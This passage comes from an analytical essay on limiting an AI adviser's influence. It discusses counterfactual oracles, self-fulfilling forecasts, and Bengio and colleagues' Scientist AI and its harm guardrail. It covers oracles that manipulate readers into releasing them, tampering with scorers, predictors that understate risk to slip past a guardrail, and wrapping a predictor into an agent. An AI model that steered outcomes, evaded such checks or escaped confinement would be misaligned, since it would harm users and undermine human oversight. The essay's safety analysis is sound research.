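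3. The bits in an answer, and how accurately people understand it, can stay the same while their conduct varies.
4. A bound on the adviser's influence must therefore refer to conduct.

### Testing the argument

By definition, an AI adviser acts only through its recipients, but engineers have to make that true of a real system. Although Armstrong and O'Rourke assume perfect confinement, somebody might leave a network connection open in the data centre, and the system could then affect other computers without anyone reading an answer.

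"Recipients" is also too narrow a word. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, gives the example of customers who alter their finances to get a better result from a credit-risk model. A customer who pays off a loan early because he has heard that it will improve his score has changed his conduct before the model rates him. The argument has to cover everyone who adjusts to the adviser's answers, including people who only expect to receive one.

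If everybody does what they would have done under the baseline, the adviser can have changed only what they think or feel. Such changes may still matter morally. If an adviser gives a dying man a false diagnosis, he has arguably been wronged, even if he would have spent his last month the same way without it. A bound on the adviser's effect on conduct would miss this.

The clinic's swapped texts and the patient who understood his doctor's warning but ignored it both support the claim about bits and meaning.

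The conclusion is slightly too strong. The premises show that bits don't measure influence, but they don't rule out using a limit on bits to restrict it. A doctor sets a dose limit in milligrams after considering what larger doses do to patients. Similarly, someone could permit only two answers after working out what readers would do with each. Whoever sets a limit has to consider readers' conduct, but the limit can apply to something easier to count.

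### Removing the incentive to steer

The main alternative is to leave the effects unbounded and ensure that the system gains nothing from them. Besides the low-bandwidth oracle, Armstrong and O'Rourke designed a counterfactual oracle, which can give answers of any length.

People ask the counterfactual oracle for a number that they can check later, such as a company's profit. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" occurs. Nobody reads the answer, and an automated system waits for the true figure and rewards the oracle for how close it came. In all other cases, the operators shut the oracle down with no reward and only then read the answer. The reward is

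R = I × S(F, o)

where F is the true figure, o is the oracle's answer, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)². The average of that score is minus the variance of F, minus the squared distance between o and the average of F. The oracle can change only the distance, so its best answer is the average of F. Because only erased answers earn anything, this is the average for a world in which nobody reads the answer. An answer that tricked its readers into releasing the oracle would earn nothing.

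The design restricts what people can ask. If they want to know whether a treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. They also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. The scheme fails if the oracle can tamper with the automated scorer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) also constructs a counterfactual oracle, as part of a family of designs that plan in a deliberately altered model of the world.

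Armstrong and O'Rourke tried their design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody read the forecasts, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. If investors and consumers read and reacted to a forecast, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network learned only from forecasts that were erased before anyone read them, and its error on those fell to zero.

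The network's forecasts remained inaccurate when people read them. A company that would have made 6 got a forecast of 6 and then made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Training gave the network no incentive to cause the extra 1.8, since it earned no reward in those cases and never learned from them. An answer given without any aim can still change what people do, and here it raised the profit of every company whose forecast was read by 30 per cent.

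Rewarding the network for accuracy on forecasts that people read would have increased its influence. For the same company, the forecast that comes true is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The extra profit would then be 4.5 instead of 1.8. Someone could cause this without intending to, by updating the forecast each year to match the previous year's result. The forecast would rise from 6 to 7.8, then 8.9, then 9.5, and so on towards 10.5.

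### Forecasts that make themselves true

Researchers call a forecast that affects its own outcome a performative prediction. The effect is common, but *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) goes too far in claiming that it occurs whenever a model's prediction concerns people, since a forecast that nobody acts on changes nothing.

A forecast that affects its own outcome causes more trouble when several different forecasts would each come true. Suppose depositors ask an adviser how likely their bank is to fail this month. If the answer is 2 per cent, they leave their money in the bank and the risk is 2 per cent, but if the answer is 95 per cent, they rush to withdraw and the risk is 95 per cent. Either answer would be accurate, and choosing between them takes one bit of information. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that even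 a system that only makes predictions could in effect choose freely among such answers.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes a way around this by asking for a separate forecast for each way people might respond. The adviser would say the risk is 2 per cent if depositors stay and 95 per cent if they withdraw. A forecast affects the outcome only through people's reactions, so once the reaction is fixed, the forecast no longer affects whether it comes true. The argument for bounding conduct relies on the same premise. The method stops the adviser from choosing between the two futures, but its answer can still start a run on the bank, because a depositor who doubts that others will stay now has a good reason to withdraw first.

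Another option is to report all the self-fulfilling values. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), written with the help of an AI assistant, develops an oracle that answers with a set of values. The set contains only one value if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. The depositors would get a set that included both 2 and 95 per cent, and would have to decide what to do.

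### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose building Scientist AI, a system with no goals. One part generates theories that explain the data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. The system keeps no memory from one question to the next. They consider an AI system dangerous in the relevant way only if it combines intelligence, the ability to act and goals. Scientist AI would have plenty of intelligence, very little ability to act and no goals.

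*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out what training such a system would require. The training data would distinguish "somebody wrote that X" from "X is true", so that the system learned to explain what people say instead of imitating them. Developers could never reward or select a version for the effects of its answers. They could add later events to the data for a new version, but only as facts for it to explain.

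A random walk shows what it means for a predictor to have no stake in the outcome. Suppose a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the probability that it moves up equals the forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25 and 75 per cent. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate. A predictor could drive the number to 10 by forecasting 75 per cent whenever the number was below 10 and 25 per cent whenever it was above, and still be perfectly accurate.

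Bengio and colleagues rule this out by requiring the predictor to treat up and down symmetrically. When the number is at zero, the forecast must be 50 per cent, whereas a predictor steering the number toward 10 would forecast 75. But they acknowledge that a predictor that always pushes the number back to zero would meet this requirement, because it treats both directions alike. The protection depends on how many such symmetries a situation has, and the choice between a bank that survives and one that fails has no obvious symmetry.

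The two versions of the proposal handle self-fulfilling forecasts differently. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested forecasting what would happen if the system's output had no effect, for example because someone deleted it at once. For the company above, that gives a forecast of 6. The 2026 version uses a forecast that still holds after its release, which would be 10.5. This forecast is more accurate, but it influences the company's profit two and a half times as much. If several forecasts would hold, software outside the predictor chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lower predicted risk of harm. Under that rule, the depositors would presumably receive the forecast of 2 per cent.

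Neither version relies on the absence of goals alone. In 2025, the proposal included a second copy of the system to check whether showing people an answer would do harm, for instance by influencing an election. The 2026 paper makes this "guardrail" precise. Designers describe a harmful event, H. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates

increase = log-odds of H if it gives the answer − log-odds of H if it gives none

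where the log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If the increase reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer.

This limits the adviser's influence, measured against what would happen if it gave no answer. So the researchers who have tried hardest to remove the incentive to steer also limit the effects of the answers, and the company forecasts show why this is necessary.

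They also prove a theorem about predictors that would get round the guardrail by understating risks. Suppose all possible predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective, and at most a fraction R of any group is dangerous before training. If training multiplies that fraction by at most C in any group, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. For example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the upper bound is one in a million.

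The proof is a few lines of algebra, but nobody can calculate C or R directly for a real system. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small because a serious harm would require many coordinated misjudgements, which nothing in the training rewards. That argument seems plausible for a hidden plot. But the theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes or people who misuse honest answers, and the paper gives requirements for a system that nobody has built yet.

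### Whether to limit conduct or outcomes

Entering a four-digit code can unlock a bicycle or open a hospital drug cabinet. A limit on conduct alone would treat both acts the same, which suggests that outcomes need their own limit.

The guardrail has an outcome bound, since H can be an outcome such as a bleed. This is the right approach for disasters, because people want to prevent them whichever acts would lead to them. But to predict whether "continue" will cause a bleed, the system has to predict both whether the patient will keep taking his tablets and what the tablets will do to him. An outcome bound therefore requires everything that a conduct bound requires, plus some medical knowledge. It also doesn't cover any effect that the designers left out of H.

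The choice of log-odds matters too. With a threshold of 0.69, which corresponds to doubling the odds, the guardrail would withhold an answer that raised a patient's risk from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 but release one that raised it from 10 per cent to 18 per cent. In a clinic with 10,000 such patients, the first answer would harm two more people and the second would harm 800 more. A limit on log-odds makes sense for a catastrophe that should almost never happen, but for bleeds it would be better to limit the increase in probability.

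The guardrail also relies on the assumption that saying nothing is the safe choice, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where it isn't need separate analysis. For example, saying nothing is unsafe when a patient who is vomiting blood asks whether to go to hospital.

### Whose wishes count

If Weaver's "desired" conduct is whatever the sender wants, nothing that a system without goals says can succeed or fail at the effectiveness level.

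A bound on influence doesn't need Weaver's word "desired", because influence is a difference from a baseline. The forecasting network had no desired outcome, and the company still made an extra 1.8. But someone has to decide which differences to limit, and each option has a drawback.

If the bound depends on what the user wants, it won't protect anyone else. A man who asks how to frighten his ex-wife may be pleased with the answer. If it depends on what the developer wants, it may protect the developer's income. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes how firms whose predictions have enough power over people can steer them towards more profitable outcomes, and such a firm is unlikely to class those outcomes as harmful. If the bound depends on no one's wishes, it has to limit every change equally, so it would block "Stop taking the ibuprofen" as readily as "Hand over your savings".

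Bengio and colleagues leave the description of H to the designers. They call the choice a very difficult normative question and don't resolve it, but add that the description needn't be perfect because it affects only the guardrail, not the training. The user's wishes seem the right test of whether advice helped him. But the people who bear the other consequences, such as the ex-wife, are neither users nor developers. This is a reason for courts or regulators to have a say in what H includes.

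### Enforcing a limit before release

Before anyone asks an AI adviser a question, an engineer can enforce a limit on the number of bits in its answer. But the effects of the answer depend on who reads it, and nobody can observe them until afterwards, which is too late to prevent an irreversible act.

The best reply is to limit predicted effects, as the guardrail does, and to test the adviser on volunteers first. But predictions can be wrong when evidence is missing. If a patient hasn't mentioned his blood thinner, "continue" may look harmless even to a perfect reasoner. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is relative to what the data support, not to the truth. Their theorems don't settle whether the data reveal the relevant hazards.

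Limiting the number of permitted answers avoids this weakness, but it doesn't account for what readers will do. The two kinds of limit therefore work best together. The engineer keeps the list short enough for someone to predict each answer's effects, and removes the answers that look dangerous. This combined limit can be enforced in advance, but it will still be wrong if the predictions are wrong.

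### Advice that is supposed to change conduct

People consult an adviser in order to act differently. As *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* puts it, "the answer influencing the world is the point rather than a bug." A rule that no answer may change the share of patients taking ibuprofen by more than 10 percentage points would forbid the best warnings while allowing feeble ones.

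One way to avoid this is to change the baseline from someone who got no answer to someone who knew and understood the relevant facts. A patient who stops taking ibuprofen because he has learned about the bleeding risk moves towards that baseline, while a pensioner who gives her savings to a fraudster moves away from it. Only movement away would count against the adviser, so a cap on that movement wouldn't limit the adviser's usefulness.

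Nobody can observe what a particular patient would decide if fully informed. A clinic could get a rough idea by giving a random sample of patients an hour with a pharmacist and recording what they decided. That would be too slow for every question, but might be worth doing for common or dangerous ones.

Even a perfect measurement of the patient's conduct would miss some manipulation. Suppose an adviser falsely tells him that one more tablet will kill him by morning, and he stops taking them, as he would have if he had understood the real risk. His conduct is the same as after an honest warning, but the method is wrong because it relied on terror and a falsehood, and gave him no reason that would survive checking. A useful test is whether an answer would keep its effect if the patient found out how the adviser had chosen it. The false warning would probably fail this test, while an honest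 one would pass.

So a developer needs a rule about methods as well as a limit on effects. Neither can replace the other, since Akbulut and colleagues found that the number of manipulative phrases in a conversation was a poor predictor of what people did afterwards. If the patient finds out that the scare was false, he may also ignore the next warning.

### Small effects on many people

Suppose an adviser shifts close decisions by one percentage point, perhaps because of a quirk in its training data. No single user would notice, but among ten million users, 100,000 would decide differently, enough to swing many elections. An experiment would need about 19,000 people in each group just to reduce its margin of error to one point.

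A limit on each answer won't necessarily prevent this. Suppose each answer multiplies the odds of some disaster by 1.001 and these increases compound. After 10,000 answers the odds would be about 22,000 times as high, so a one-in-a-million risk would become about 2 per cent. To keep ten million answers from more than doubling the odds, we would have to limit each answer to an increase of about 0.000007 per cent, which is far too small for anyone to estimate.

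Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second threshold for the deployment as a whole. They suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers or keeping a running total of the risk, but leave the details to future work. They also leave open whether their guarantee holds when several predictors interact.

Their example of widespread harm is a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail has to make 100 wrong judgements for each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 would make any particular error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The figure could still mislead, because the same network judges every conversation. If it underrates the danger of a common phrase, it will do so for everyone who hears that phrase, without any further coordination.

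Large numbers of users make small effects easier to measure. A developer with ten million users could give a random 1 per cent of them a different version of the adviser and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. Outsiders can't run that experiment, so they would have to rely on the developer to run it and publish the results.

### When a program reads the answer

Weaver's broader definition of communication also covers machines. An AI adviser's answer can go straight to a program that acts on it, with no person in between who might misunderstand it, ignore it or seek a second opinion.

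Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal. Other software would carry out each answer and put the results into the next question. Every answer would be an honest prediction about a hypothetical agent, and the predictor would have no goal of its own, but the combined system would still pursue the user's goal.

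Programs also make some limits easier to set, because an engineer can read the code to find out what a program will do. If a fridge controller accepts only "cool" and "wait", a technical limit on the adviser's answers also limits what the controller does. But if a program runs any code it receives, a single long answer could do whatever the program has permission to do, so it makes sense to limit those permissions instead.

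*AI Safety* (2026) uses the example of software that proposes to install a patch. Scientist AI would predict the consequences, while independent checks and operational controls would apply to both it and the software. The guardrail's verdict is a single bit, "allow" or "block". If it wrongly allows the patch, thousands of machines may install it before anyone reads the log, unless an engineer has built in a delay or a person has to approve the installation first.
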